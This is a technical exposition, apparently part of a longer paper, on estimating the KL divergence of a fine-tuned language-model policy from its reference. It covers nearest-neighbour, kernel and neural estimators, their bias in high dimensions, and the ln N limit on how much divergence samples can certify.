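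| Xᵢ | εᵢ (nearest other X) | νᵢ (nearest Y) | νᵢ/εᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (to 1) | 0.5 (to 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 (to 0) | 0.5 (to 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 (to 1) | 1 (to 2) | 0.5 |

The average of ln(νᵢ/εᵢ) is ln 0.5 = −0.693, and adding ln(3/2) = 0.405 gives an estimate of about −0.29 nats. Swapping the two samples gives −0.23. Like k1, this estimator can give negative values. Three points per sample are far too few for a useful estimate of the divergence, but larger samples can also give negative estimates when the true divergence is small compared with the noise.

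Pérez-Cruz proves convergence by splitting the estimate into three terms: the k1 average computed with the true densities, minus the average of log(π/π̂), plus the average of log(π_ref/π̂_ref). The last two are error terms, which tend to the same constant and so cancel in the limit. They approach it at different speeds, so with finite samples they generally do not cancel exactly. The X points come from π, so they always have other X points nearby, but the nearest Y may be far away where π_ref is low. If the two distributions are identical and each X point has as many possible neighbours in X as in Y, the error terms match on average at every sample size and the estimate is unbiased.

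He illustrates this with two overlapping Gaussian clouds in two dimensions, one broad and the other narrower and off to one side. The divergence of the narrow cloud from the broad one is 0.63 nats, and the estimate converged quickly because every point in the narrow cloud had neighbours from the broad one. In the other direction the divergence is 1.77 nats, and the estimate was still strongly biased at sample sizes where the first had settled. Drift is therefore easier to estimate when a fine-tuned policy has narrowed to part of what the reference policy already produced than when it now produces things the reference rarely did.

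### Counting neighbours instead of measuring distances

The estimators so far fix the number of neighbours and measure how far the ball has to reach. As *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) points out, the number of points in a ball can serve as a density estimate just as well as the radius. Noshad, Moon and colleagues (2017), in *Direct Estimation of Information Divergence Using Nearest Neighbor Ratios*, pool the two samples and, for each reference point Yⱼ, count how many of its k nearest neighbours are X points (Nⱼ) and how many are other Y points (Mⱼ). The estimated density ratio of π to π_ref at Yⱼ is

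tⱼ = (M/N) × Nⱼ/(Mⱼ + 1).

The added 1 prevents division by zero. The average now runs over reference points, so each log-ratio ln t must be weighted by the ratio t. The KL estimate is therefore the average of t ln t, or zero if that average is negative.

With the same six points and k = 2, the points 0.5 and 2 each have two X neighbours, so t = 2 for both. The point 5 has one neighbour from each sample, so t = 0.5. The average of t ln t is 0.81 nats, compared with −0.29 from the distance-based estimate. The true density ratio averages exactly 1 over the reference distribution, but these estimates average 1.5, another sign that the sample is too small.

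Counting needs no value for d, and Noshad and colleagues point out that it works with distances other than Euclidean distance. It is also less affected by the edges of the data. When a ball extends beyond the region where the data lie, the empty space lowers both counts by about the same proportion, so its effect mostly cancels in their ratio.

On the other hand, no tⱼ can exceed k when the samples are equal in size, however extreme the true ratio is. The cancellation that allows a small fixed k in the distance estimator also no longer works. Noshad and colleagues bound the bias by one term that grows with k/N and another proportional to 1/k, so k has to increase with the sample size. They tested this on a Gaussian and a uniform square in two dimensions, with k set to 20, 40 and 60. Small values of k gave less bias on small samples and more on large ones. The spread of the estimates hardly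 depended on k.

### Kernel density estimates and their bandwidth

A kernel density estimator places a bump on every sample point and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = [1/(n hᵈ)] Σ κ((x − xᵢ)/h)

The kernel κ is usually a Gaussian, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. The plug-in estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) computes one kernel density from each policy's sample and substitutes both into the average log-ratio. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for embedded text that leaves out a point's own bump when estimating the density of the sample it came from. Otherwise, the peak of that bump would make the estimated density at the point too high.

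The estimate can depend heavily on the bandwidth h. On the six-point example, averaging over the X points, a Gaussian kernel gives −2.66 nats with h = 0.5, −0.55 with h = 1 and −0.03 with h = 2. Most of the change comes from the point at 3, which is two units from its nearest X neighbour, so its estimated density under π is almost zero when h is small.

A nearest-neighbour estimate is a kind of kernel estimate. As Berrett, Samworth and Yuan (2016) observe in *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances*, its bandwidth adapts to the data and to the location, so it is wider where points are sparser. A fixed bandwidth h is the same everywhere. The best h for estimating entropy also differs from the best h for estimating the density. Berrett and colleagues cite earlier work showing that entropy estimates can converge even when the bandwidth is too small for the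 density estimate to converge, because averaging over the sample removes some of the extra roughness.

Kernel methods are also harder to run. The simple version compares every pair of points. Singh and Póczos note in *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation* (2016) that the versions with strong guarantees require knowing in advance where the density is positive, and can need demanding numerical integration.

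### Choosing k, or combining several values

A small k keeps the ball small, so the density is nearly constant inside it, but each log-density estimate is noisy because it uses very few points. A larger k reduces the noise but increases the bias. For 1,000 points from a one-dimensional normal distribution, Berrett and colleagues' results imply that the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator has a standard deviation of 0.051 nats with k = 1 and 0.030 with k = 5. Averaging −ln p using the true density would give 0.022, so most of the possible reduction in noise comes from the first few neighbours. Pérez-Cruz's two-cloud experiment showed the drawback of a large k, as estimates with k = 10 took longer to converge than those with k = 1.

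A large sample can support a larger k, but Pérez-Cruz (2008) proves in *Estimation of Information Theoretic Measures for Continuous Random Variables* that the estimates fail to converge if k grows in proportion to the sample. The ball then always holds the same share of the probability and never shrinks. A common compromise is to set k to the square root of the sample size. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) found this the most reliable choice in four dimensions for estimating the divergence between a sample and a model whose density is known. Only one density is estimated in that setting, so nothing cancels the digamma term, and a fixed k needs the explicit correction. The same would apply given samples from a fine-tuned policy and a formula for the reference density.

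Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú found that choosing k adaptively speeds up convergence. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) avoids choosing k separately for each point because that takes too much computation. It uses a faster rule of thumb instead, with no guarantee on the bias.

Ensemble estimators avoid picking one k by combining several so that their biases cancel. In four dimensions, the main bias of the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator is roughly proportional to the square root of k. The bias with k = 16 is therefore about twice the bias with k = 4, and

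2 × (estimate with k = 4) − (estimate with k = 16)

removes most of it. The weights, 2 and −1, add up to one, so the entropy itself is unaffected. Higher dimensions have more bias terms and need more values of k. Berrett and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights and a smooth enough density, the combined estimate is asymptotically as precise as averaging the true log-densities, in any number of dimensions. The unweighted estimator typically manages this only in three or fewer. *Ensemble Estimation of Distributional Functionals via k-Nearest Neighbors* (2017) builds an ensemble for divergences from the same density estimates as the two-sample formula, and Noshad and colleagues do it for neighbour counts. Kernel ensembles combine bandwidths in the same way.

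The biases cancel only if the density is smooth enough for them to follow the predicted pattern. The number of derivatives this requires rises with the dimension d. Berrett and colleagues need more than d/2, and the neighbour-counting ensemble needs at least d. This is a mild condition in three dimensions, but nobody could check it in several hundred.

Another approach is to try to flatten an uneven density instead of correcting for it. *Nonparametric Estimation of Joint Entropy via Partitioned Sample-Spacing* (2025) describes estimators that train a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to map the sample to a nearly uniform one. They estimate the entropy of the mapped sample, then adjust for how much the map stretched the space. This substantially lowers the bias in high dimensions but requires training a network.

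### What the estimators assume

All these methods assume that a density exists, which implies that no two sample points coincide. Text can easily violate this assumption. If a model gives the same short answer twice, the two embeddings are identical, so with k = 1 the distance εᵢ is zero and the two-sample estimate is infinite. If the reference policy gives an answer that π also gives exactly once, νᵢ is zero and the estimate is minus infinity. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* reports estimates for binary images that were reliable in 6 to 15 dimensions but exploded in fewer, probably because there were so few distinct images. Adding a little random noise to every point restores a density, but Pillutla and colleagues show that the noise can lower the true divergence and never raise it.

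The density must also be nearly constant across each ball. Gao, Oh and Viswanath give an example where it isn't, a uniform density on a rectangle ℓ units long and 1/ℓ wide. The area is 1, so the entropy is zero for every ℓ. With ℓ = 1,000 and 1,000 points, nearest neighbours are typically half a unit apart, but the rectangle is only a thousandth of a unit wide, so nearly all of each ball lies outside the rectangle. The Kozachenko-Leonenko estimate with k = 1 would be about 6 nats. A larger sample would eventually fix this, but for any sample size, a long enough rectangle would make the estimate wrong again.

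Edges cause a milder form of the same error. For a uniform density between 0 and 1, a calculation by Berrett and colleagues implies that the estimator above is too high by 0.386k/n. With 100 points, the error is 0.004 nats for k = 1 and 0.039 nats for k = 10.

Two-sample estimators also need the reference density to be positive wherever π's is, and many proofs assume more. Zhao and Lai's variance bound requires the ratio of π's density to π_ref's to be bounded, and Noshad and colleagues require both densities to lie between two positive constants. Two Gaussians with equal width and different centres satisfy neither condition, because their ratio grows without limit in the tails. The estimator may still work in this case, and Zhao and Lai's bias bound covers it, but their variance bound does not.

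Some assumption about the smoothness of the density is unavoidable. Zhao and Lai compare a uniform density on the unit interval with one made up of m steps of different heights. Estimating the divergence between them is as hard as estimating the entropy of a discrete distribution with m outcomes, and m can be far larger than any sample. So no estimator can have an error that shrinks at a guaranteed rate for all continuous densities. A thousand points cannot show whether a density has a billion tiny steps, so anyone who uses these estimators has to assume smoothness without being able to confirm it from the sample. *On the Consistency of the Kozachenko Leonenko Entropy Estimate* (Devroye and Gyorfi, 2022) lists as an open problem whether any estimator even converges, at whatever speed, for every density with finite entropy.

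## Bias and variance as dimension grows

For smooth densities, the variance of a nearest-neighbour estimate falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, in any number of dimensions, as it does for an ordinary average. The bias falls more slowly in higher dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, a common length for text embeddings, the bias barely falls as n grows, and the estimate can be several times too large or have the wrong sign.

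### Convergence rates

Gao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed k, the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator has a bias of order n^(−1/d) and a variance of order 1/n, ignoring powers of ln n and constant factors that can depend on d and the density. They assume that the density is bounded, that its second derivatives are bounded except at edges of finite total area, and that it is almost never close to zero. The only densities they know that meet the last condition stay above some positive constant wherever they are not zero. Their proof covers a slightly modified estimator, which ignores a point's distance to its k-th neighbour if that distance is unusually long.

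An estimate's mean squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. In one or two dimensions, the bias of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks at least as fast as its standard deviation, so the typical error falls as n^(−1/2) and four times the data halves it. From three dimensions upwards, the bias shrinks more slowly than the standard deviation and, with enough data, accounts for most of the error.

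For the two-sample KL estimator, Zhao and Lai treat two cases. Let n be the smaller of the two sample sizes. In the first case, both densities lie in bounded regions and stay between two positive constants there. The bias is then of order (ln n/n)^(1/d). In the second case, both densities are smooth everywhere and fade towards zero. The bias is then of order

n^(−2γ/(d+2)) ln n,

where γ, which is at most 1, describes how often π produces points in thinly populated regions. The share of π's points that fall where either density is below t must be at most proportional to t^γ. Zhao and Lai give γ = 1 for a Gaussian and 1/2 for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The value also depends on how the two densities compare. If both are Gaussian but π has twice the variance of π_ref, many of π's points land where π_ref is nearly zero, and γ is about 1/2.

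Because n is the smaller sample size, a million samples from the reference policy don't make up for having only a thousand from the fine-tuned one. The variance bound holds only if the density ratio is bounded. It has a term of order 1/N for the fine-tuned sample and a term of order 1/M, multiplied by powers of logarithms, for the reference sample.

No estimator could improve much on these rates without further assumptions. A minimax lower bound gives the error the best estimator would make on the hardest densities in a class. Zhao and Lai derive one for each of their two cases, and in both the exponent nearly matches that of the nearest-neighbour estimator. The bounds apply to every method that works from the two samples alone, including kernel estimators and neural networks. Faster rates are possible if the edges of the two regions are known in advance, since an estimator could then correct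 for them.

Results for entropy are similar. Gao and colleagues' lower bound leaves a gap above two dimensions, but *The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal* (Jiao, Gao and Han, 2017) closes most of it under different assumptions. It considers densities on a cube whose opposite faces are joined, so that there are no edges, and allows them to be arbitrarily close to zero. If s, between 0 and 2, is roughly the number of derivatives the density has, the typical error is of order n^(−s/(s+d)) ln n, or n^(−1/2) if that is larger. No estimator can do much better for such densities. With s = 2 the exponent is 2/(d+2), the same as Zhao and Lai's for γ = 1. The nearest-neighbour estimator reaches this rate without using the value of s, which many competing methods require.

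Singh and Póczos give a bias bound of order (k/n)^(2/d) for densities with two derivatives, so the bound is about the same for the tenth neighbour among 1,000 points as for the nearest among 100. Here d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data locally vary, rather than the length of the vectors. The bound requires the integral of p^(−2/d) over the region where p is positive to be finite. That integral is infinite for any density that is positive on the whole space, including a Gaussian, although Singh and Póczos say the bound covers Gaussians. The bound is safer for densities that fade smoothly to zero at the edge of a bounded region.

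### Where the bias comes from

The bias comes from treating the density as constant inside each ball. The ball's radius r is roughly proportional to (k/n)^(1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many points.

Away from any edge, the density's slope adds little bias, because the density is higher on one side of the ball and lower on the other, and the two differences nearly cancel. The remaining error comes from the density's curvature. It is proportional to r² and gives a bias of order n^(−2/d). Gao and colleagues point out an algebraic mistake in an earlier analysis, which took this error to be proportional to r^(2d). The bias would then fall as n⁻² in every dimension, with no curse of dimensionality.

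At an edge, part of the ball sticks out into empty space and the density estimate is too low. More data doesn't reduce the error at an affected point, but reduces the share of points within the ball's radius r of an edge. That share is proportional to r, so the resulting bias is of order n^(−1/d) and outweighs the bias from curvature. Singh and Póczos found that a 2015 textbook proof had overlooked this edge bias.

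In high dimensions, nearly every point is close to a boundary. For a uniform density on a cube with sides of length 1, the share of points within 0.01 of a face is 6% in three dimensions, 64% in 50 and practically 100% in 1,024.

A density that fades gradually has tails instead of edges. Points in the tails are so sparse that the nearest-neighbour ball around one may reach into much denser regions. For KL divergence, the worst points are those where π still produces samples but π_ref rarely does.

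### Why the estimate looks stable

Unlike the bias, the variance falls as 1/n in any dimension, because each sample point influences only a few others. Replacing one point changes the neighbour distances of the points that had it, or now have its replacement, among their k nearest, and each of those points contributes only 1/n of the average. Singh and Póczos bound the number of affected points using the kissing number, which is the maximum number of equal balls that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24, so the constant in the variance bound can become very large as dimension grows.

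When variance is low and bias is high, repeated estimates agree closely on a wrong value. Suppose that estimates from 1,000 samples in 50 dimensions are 5 nats too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100,000 samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, but at Zhao and Lai's rate for Gaussian tails, ignoring the logarithm, the bias falls only to 4.2 nats. The average estimate was 10 standard deviations below the true value and is now 84 below it. Someone who judged accuracy by the spread of repeated estimates would conclude that it had improved tenfold.

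The table applies the same rate to other dimensions. It again omits logarithmic factors, so the bias is proportional to n^(−2/(d+2)), and cutting it to a tenth takes 10^((d+2)/2) times as much data.

| Dimension d | Extra data to cut the bias tenfold | Bias left after going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 times | 1% |
| 4 | 10³ times | 10% |
| 10 | 10⁶ times | 32% |
| 50 | 10²⁶ times | 77% |
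| 1,024 | 10⁵¹³ times | 99% |

Collecting the extra samples is feasible with effort in four dimensions, but not in 50. In 1,024 dimensions, the number required far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. Densities with sharp edges need even more data, since cutting the bias tenfold takes 10ᵈ times as many samples.

### Gaussian clouds in 1,024 dimensions

The theorems keep d fixed while n grows and leave out the constants, so they can't give the size of the error for a thousand points in 1,024 dimensions. For Gaussian clouds, the error can be calculated directly, because nearly all the distances between points are almost equal in high dimensions.

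*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) gives the theorem that, as d grows, independent draws from a standard Gaussian concentrate near a sphere of radius √d and the distance between any two of them approaches √(2d). *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data* (2026) describes the same effect in structured data. Appending d coordinates of pure noise to a two-dimensional dataset makes all the pairwise distances gather around √(2d) times the noise's standard deviation, whatever the original data looked like.

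Distances between random points become relatively similar as d grows because a squared distance is the sum of d independent terms. For points drawn from a standard Gaussian, this sum has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of only √(8d). With d = 1,024, the distance between two random points averages 45.3, with a standard deviation of about 1. The nearest of 1,000 other points is typically about 42 away, only 6% closer than the average one.

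A ball of that radius is far too large for the assumption of nearly constant density to hold. A typical point lies 32 from the centre of the cloud, so the ball around it contains the centre, where the density is e⁵¹², or about 10²²², times as high as at the point itself.

The following figures come from a leading-order calculation that replaces each squared distance with its average. This is reasonable when d is much larger than ln n, and ln n is only 21 for a billion samples. With equal sample sizes, the two-sample estimate then becomes

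estimate ≈ (d/2) ln(A/B),

where A is the average squared distance from a π point to a π_ref point and B is the average squared distance between two π points. The choice of k no longer matters. With d = 1,024, a 1% error in the ratio of distances shifts the estimate by about 10 nats.

Suppose first that fine-tuning moves the centre of the cloud by a distance δ and leaves its shape alone. Both clouds are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the true divergence is δ²/2. Here B is 2d and A is 2d + δ², and the estimate tends to

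(d/2) ln(1 + δ²/2d) ≈ δ²/4,

which is half the true value. The log-density of a Gaussian depends on a point's squared distance from the centre of the cloud, which is about d. The estimator uses distances to other sampled points instead, and their own scatter doubles the squared distance to 2d. The same δ² is therefore only half as large a change in relative terms.

Now suppose that π and π_ref have the same centre, but π has a standard deviation of σ in every direction and π_ref still has 1. The true divergence is (d/2)(σ² − 1 − ln σ²), A is (1 + σ²)d and B is 2σ²d. If π is 10% narrower than π_ref, the true divergence is 10.6 nats and the estimate is about 57. If π is 10% wider, the true divergence is 9.9 nats and the estimate is about −46.

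| Change from π_ref to π, with d = 1,024 | True KL(π‖π_ref), nats | Estimate, leading order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Centre moves by 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Spread 1% narrower | 0.1 | 5 |
| Spread 10% narrower | 10.6 | 57 |
| Spread 10% wider | 9.9 | −46 |
| Spread 10% wider and centre moves by 14.7 | 117 | 0 |

Small changes in spread give the largest relative errors because the estimate is roughly proportional to the change, while the true divergence is proportional to its square. In the last row, the wider spread moves π's points farther from each other, and the move takes them farther from the reference points by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so the estimate is zero although the true divergence is 117 nats.

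With finite samples, the nearest neighbours are somewhat closer than average. For 1,000 samples from each policy, a rough correction for this changes the non-zero estimates by about 5%, which is far too little to make them accurate.

The error therefore depends on the kind of drift, so multiplying every estimate by a fixed factor can't remove it. The estimates also don't reliably rank models by drift. A policy whose centre moved by 4 and one whose spread narrowed by 10% have true divergences of 8 and 10.6 nats, but the estimate for the second is 14 times the estimate for the first. A large negative estimate is obviously wrong, but an estimate of 57 nats looks plausible.

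### Simulations in low and moderate dimensions

Zhao and Lai checked their rates by simulation in one, two and three dimensions, with k = 3 and equal sample sizes. They repeated each one-dimensional experiment 100,000 times and each of the others 10,000 times to separate the bias from the noise. The table gives the exponent b for which the bias fell as n^(−b), with the predicted value in brackets.

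| Densities of π and π_ref | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a cube; uniform on a cube twice as wide around it | 1.01 (1.00) | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.34 (0.33) |
| Unit Gaussians with centres 1 apart in every coordinate | 0.68 (0.67) | 0.47 (0.50) | 0.36 (0.40) |
| Gaussians with the same centre; π_ref has twice the variance | 0.90 (0.67) | 0.68 (0.50) | 0.45 (0.40) |

For the uniform densities, the theory predicts the exponents almost perfectly. Cutting the bias tenfold took about ten times as much data in one dimension and would take nearly 900 times as much in three. The variance fell almost exactly as 1/n for the uniform densities and the Gaussians with a common centre. For the Gaussians with different centres, the variance exponent was below 1 and fell from 0.94 to 0.85 to 0.81 as the dimension rose. The variance theorem doesn't cover that pair, and Zhao and Lai suggest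 that such pairs may be harder.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar check on the entropy estimator with uniform densities on cubes, and the error again fell at nearly the rate given by their upper bound. They concluded that the remaining gap in the theory is probably in the lower bound.

*Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* compares estimators in 4, 10, 25 and 50 dimensions, using 100 to 50,000 samples from a weakly correlated Gaussian with mean 1 in every coordinate and a standard Gaussian as the reference. In four dimensions, setting k to the square root of the sample size gave reliable estimates with about 5,000 samples or more. The digamma correction for a fixed k gave a slight improvement over the same range. All the estimators became less stable as the dimension rose.

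Because the reference density was known, estimation errors could not partly cancel, as they can when both densities are estimated from samples. The true divergence also grew with dimension, from about 2 nats in 4 dimensions to about 25 nats in 50 dimensions, so some increase in absolute error would be expected anyway.

The same study also tests a workaround. For simulated data with 25 weakly correlated coordinates and 10,000 points, it treats the coordinates as independent, estimates a one-dimensional divergence for each and adds them up. The sum was accurate enough to recover the correct number of clusters, which was the study's purpose, but it misses any drift in how the coordinates depend on each other. If two independent Gaussian coordinates acquired a correlation of 0.9 while each kept its own distribution, the true divergence would be 0.83 nats, but the sum would be zero.

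### How far smoothness helps

Minimax rates describe the hardest densities in a class, and embedded text may be much easier. Some evidence supports this. In Zhao and Lai's simulations, the bias for Gaussians with a common centre fell faster than predicted. They explain that the theory allows for the same curvature everywhere, whereas a Gaussian curves less where its density is low. Gao and colleagues also report a six-dimensional test with 100 to 3,000 samples in which the nearest-neighbour estimator beat two kernel-based ones, even though its theoretical rate was the slowest of the three. At practical sample sizes, the constants that the theorems leave out can matter more than the exponents in the rates.

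Jiao and colleagues give a rate that shows how much smoothness could help. If the density stays above a positive constant and has s derivatives, the best achievable error is of order n^(−4s/(4s+d)), or n^(−1/2) if that is larger. With two derivatives, a tenfold cut in error takes about 18 million times as much data in 50 dimensions, instead of 10²⁶ times as much. In 1,024 dimensions it takes 10¹²⁹ times as much, instead of 10⁵¹³. These reductions are huge, but the task is still impossible. The error reaches the ordinary n^(−1/2) only if the density has at least d/4 derivatives, which means 256 in 1,024 dimensions.

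The plain nearest-neighbour estimator can't take advantage of that much smoothness because it has a positive kernel, and Jiao and colleagues explain that no such estimator benefits from more than two derivatives. Singh and Póczos mention only one method known to reach the best rate for every degree of smoothness and every dimension. Its running time is proportional to 2ᵈn³, which is about 10²⁴ operations for 1,000 points in 50 dimensions. Its inventors recommend less accurate estimators for datasets of moderate size.

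The ensembles that Berrett and colleagues analyse take much less computation, but they need estimates with clearly different biases, such as those for k = 4 and k = 16 in four dimensions. The main bias is proportional to k^(2/d), so in 1,024 dimensions, even the main biases for k = 1 and k = 1,000 differ by only 1.4%. Cancelling them requires weights of about 75 and −74, which magnify any other difference between the two estimates about 75 times. The cancellation would remove only the first of a long series of bias terms.

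The worked examples above are not worst cases either. They use Gaussians, which have infinitely many derivatives, and the estimates were still wrong by a factor of two, by a factor of five or in sign. Knowing the shape of the distribution helps far more than smoothness does. If both distributions were known to be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, only the distance between their centres would need to be estimated. With centres 4 apart in 1,024 dimensions and 1,000 samples from each policy, this would give a divergence of 8 nats with a standard error of about 0.2, while the nearest-neighbour estimate from the same samples would be about 4. For embedded text, the shape would have to be guessed, and a wrong guess would introduce its own bias.

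## How large a divergence samples can certify

The error rates for nearest-neighbour estimators depend on smoothness, which nobody can confirm from a sample. Without assuming smoothness, one can still compute a lower bound on KL(π‖π_ref) that holds with, say, 99% confidence for any two distributions. But with only N samples from the reference policy, this bound can't be larger than ln N.

### The ln N ceiling

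In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) study rules that compute a lower bound on KL(π‖π_ref) for a chosen error rate δ. The rules can use the probability of any text under π, but only N independent samples from π_ref. They must also be distribution-free, meaning that for every pair of distributions, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper proves that any such rule returns at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. A rule that is right 99% of the time therefore exceeds ln N at most 4% of the time, however large the true divergence is.

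Their proof compares π_ref with a mixture:

π_mix = (1 − 1/N) π_ref + (1/N) π

The model π_mix responds as the fine-tuned policy π would about once in N responses, and as π_ref would otherwise. It gives every text at least 1/N of the probability that π gives it, so the log-ratio of π to π_mix is at most ln N for every text. The average of this log-ratio over π's responses, KL(π‖π_mix), is therefore also at most ln N.

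A sample of N responses from π_mix includes none from π with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 and approaches 37% for large N. When that happens, the sample has the same distribution as one from π_ref. So if a rule returned more than ln N on more than a fraction 4δ of samples from π_ref, it would also do so on more than a fraction δ of samples from π_mix. Every such answer is wrong for π_mix, so the rule would break its guarantee.

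A sample of 5,000 reference responses can certify a divergence of at most 8.5 nats, and a million responses can certify at most 13.8. Certifying 50 nats requires at least e⁵⁰ responses, or about 5 × 10²¹. N is the total number of responses across all prompts, because the same mixture can be applied to each prompt.

The drift of some real models is below the limit. The movie-review model that Amini and colleagues trained had a divergence of 6.76 nats, and the theorem does not rule out certifying that with about 900 or more reference responses. The divergence of longer responses soon exceeds the limit. At 0.02 nats per token, it passes 8.5 nats after about 430 tokens. Certifying the median divergence for fine-tuned models in the comparison by Kishino and colleagues, about 270 nats per passage, would require about 10¹¹⁷ samples.

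A simple test can come close to the ceiling. Suppose π opens every answer with a certain phrase, and none of 5,000 reference responses contains it. With 95% confidence, π_ref uses the phrase in fewer than 0.06% of its responses. Sorting texts into those with the phrase and those without can't increase the divergence, so KL(π‖π_ref) is at least −ln 0.0006, or 7.4 nats. This bound requires the user to choose the phrase before looking at the reference responses. If π_ref uses the phrase once in a billion responses, the true divergence is at least 20.7 nats, but 5,000 samples can't show that.

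### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits the divergence that samples can guarantee, but an estimator can still return a larger figure. A nearest-neighbour estimator can return 40 nats from 5,000 samples of each policy, and that figure may be right. But if the mixture replaces π_ref, the divergence is at most 8.5 nats, and 37% of the time the mixture's samples are just like those from π_ref. The samples therefore can't guarantee the other 31.5 nats without an assumption that excludes the mixture.

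McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator whose estimates can far exceed the ceiling. It estimates mutual information, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. They fit one model to the first variable alone and another to the first variable given the second, then subtract the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. On pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, the estimate was 104.2. The estimate was almost the same when they deliberately fitted the wrong family of distributions.

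The method was also tested on news articles. It estimated the mutual information at 120 bits (83 nats) for related pairs and −2.4 bits for random pairs, close to the correct value of zero. The 83-nat estimate is plausible but not guaranteed. The corresponding theorem for mutual information limits any lower bound that holds with 99% confidence to 2 ln N + 5, which is 27 nats for the 68,348 article pairs in the training set.

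Assumptions about the distributions can remove the ceiling. For the 1,024-dimensional Gaussian clouds of known width discussed earlier, 1,000 samples from each are enough to measure a divergence of 50 nats to within about 0.5. Assuming Gaussian distributions excludes the mixture used in the proof.

For language models, the mixture is much harder to exclude. A model trained on web text will occasionally write like a chat assistant. The divergence depends heavily on whether it does so once in ten thousand responses or once in 10²⁰, and a sample of 5,000 can't distinguish the two.

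Smoothness assumptions can reduce the number of samples an estimator needs, but they may not hold when variables are strongly dependent. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) analyses an estimator based on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. If the slope of the log-density changes at a limited rate, the number of samples the estimator needs grows in proportion to the dimension and more slowly than the mutual information. However, as two variables become more dependent, the density of one given the other gets narrower and its logarithm steeper, so any fixed limit on that rate eventually fails. When the true mutual information was 128 nats in 64 dimensions, the estimator returned about 100 nats for Gaussian variables and about 50 for variables with the same dependence but uniform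 distributions.

Reducing the number of dimensions doesn't avoid the ceiling, because the theorem applies in any space. In tests by Foresti and colleagues, all the estimators levelled off at high values, most markedly in low dimensions.

The theorem assumes that the samples are independent, complete responses. Some APIs also let a user supply the start of a response for the model to continue, which gives more information. The chain rule, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also uses to study models before and after reinforcement learning, splits the sequence KL into per-token terms. If a user gives π_ref prefixes sampled from π and draws one token after each, the limit of ln N therefore applies to the average divergence per token instead of to the whole response. For 500-token responses, this raises the limit on the sequence KL 500-fold. Certifying an average of only 0.02 nats per token would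 still take many requests.

### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

Many neural estimators of KL divergence use a lower bound due to the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any bounded function f that assigns a number to each text,

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_π[f] − ln E_ref[eᶠ],

where E_π and E_ref are averages over responses from π and π_ref. The two sides are equal when f is the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref), with or without an added constant. In the two-answer example, where fine-tuning moved a 50/50 split to 90/10, a function that is 1 for A and 0 for B gives 0.9 − ln(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.28 nats. The log-ratio gives the full 0.37.

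Samples are enough to estimate both averages, so f can be a neural network trained to maximize the right-hand side. Belghazi and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as MINE (mutual information neural estimation).

The average of eᶠ is hard to estimate because texts that π_ref almost never produces can dominate it. Suppose f ranges from 0 to F. In the most favourable sample, f is F for every response from π and 0 for every response from π_ref. The estimate is then F, which training can increase without limit. But at least a quarter of the time, N responses from π_ref will miss a kind of text that makes up 1/N of its output. If f equals F on that kind of text, the true average of eᶠ is at least e^F/N, and the true bound is at most F − (F − ln N) = ln N. A guarantee must hold in this case too, so it can't exceed ln N.

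The problem remains even if the network learns the exact log-ratio f. Song and Ermon (2019) show in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that the average of eᶠ over n reference responses then has a variance of at least (e^KL − 1)/n. The true average is 1, but with a divergence of 10 nats and 5,000 responses, the standard deviation of the sample average is at least 2.1. Most samples contain too few of the rare texts that contribute most to the average, so the average is usually too low and the estimated divergence too high. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the sampled version of the formula is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

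McAllester and Stratos found that the number of samples MINE needs grows exponentially with the range of f. They traced Belghazi and colleagues' earlier claim that a moderate number is enough to a misapplied inequality. *Reducing the Variance of Variational Estimates of Mutual Information* (2020) gives a corrected error bound, which contains the factor e^(2M) when f takes values between −M and M.

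In McAllester and Stratos's Gaussian test, where the true value was 106.3 nats, the plain Donsker-Varadhan estimate was 62 and MINE's was 35. Each training step used 128 samples, and ln 128 is 4.85, so both estimates were well above the ceiling for one batch. These results overstate how well the methods work, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one using the true answer. Both methods were also unstable, and numerical failures often made their estimates useless.

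InfoNCE, a popular alternative, trains a network to pick the matching item out of K candidates. Its estimate can't exceed ln K, and in the same test it was exactly 4.85. It also underestimates divergences within that limit. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) calculate that with four candidates and a true divergence of 2 bits, which equals the limit, the estimate can reach only 1.19 bits.

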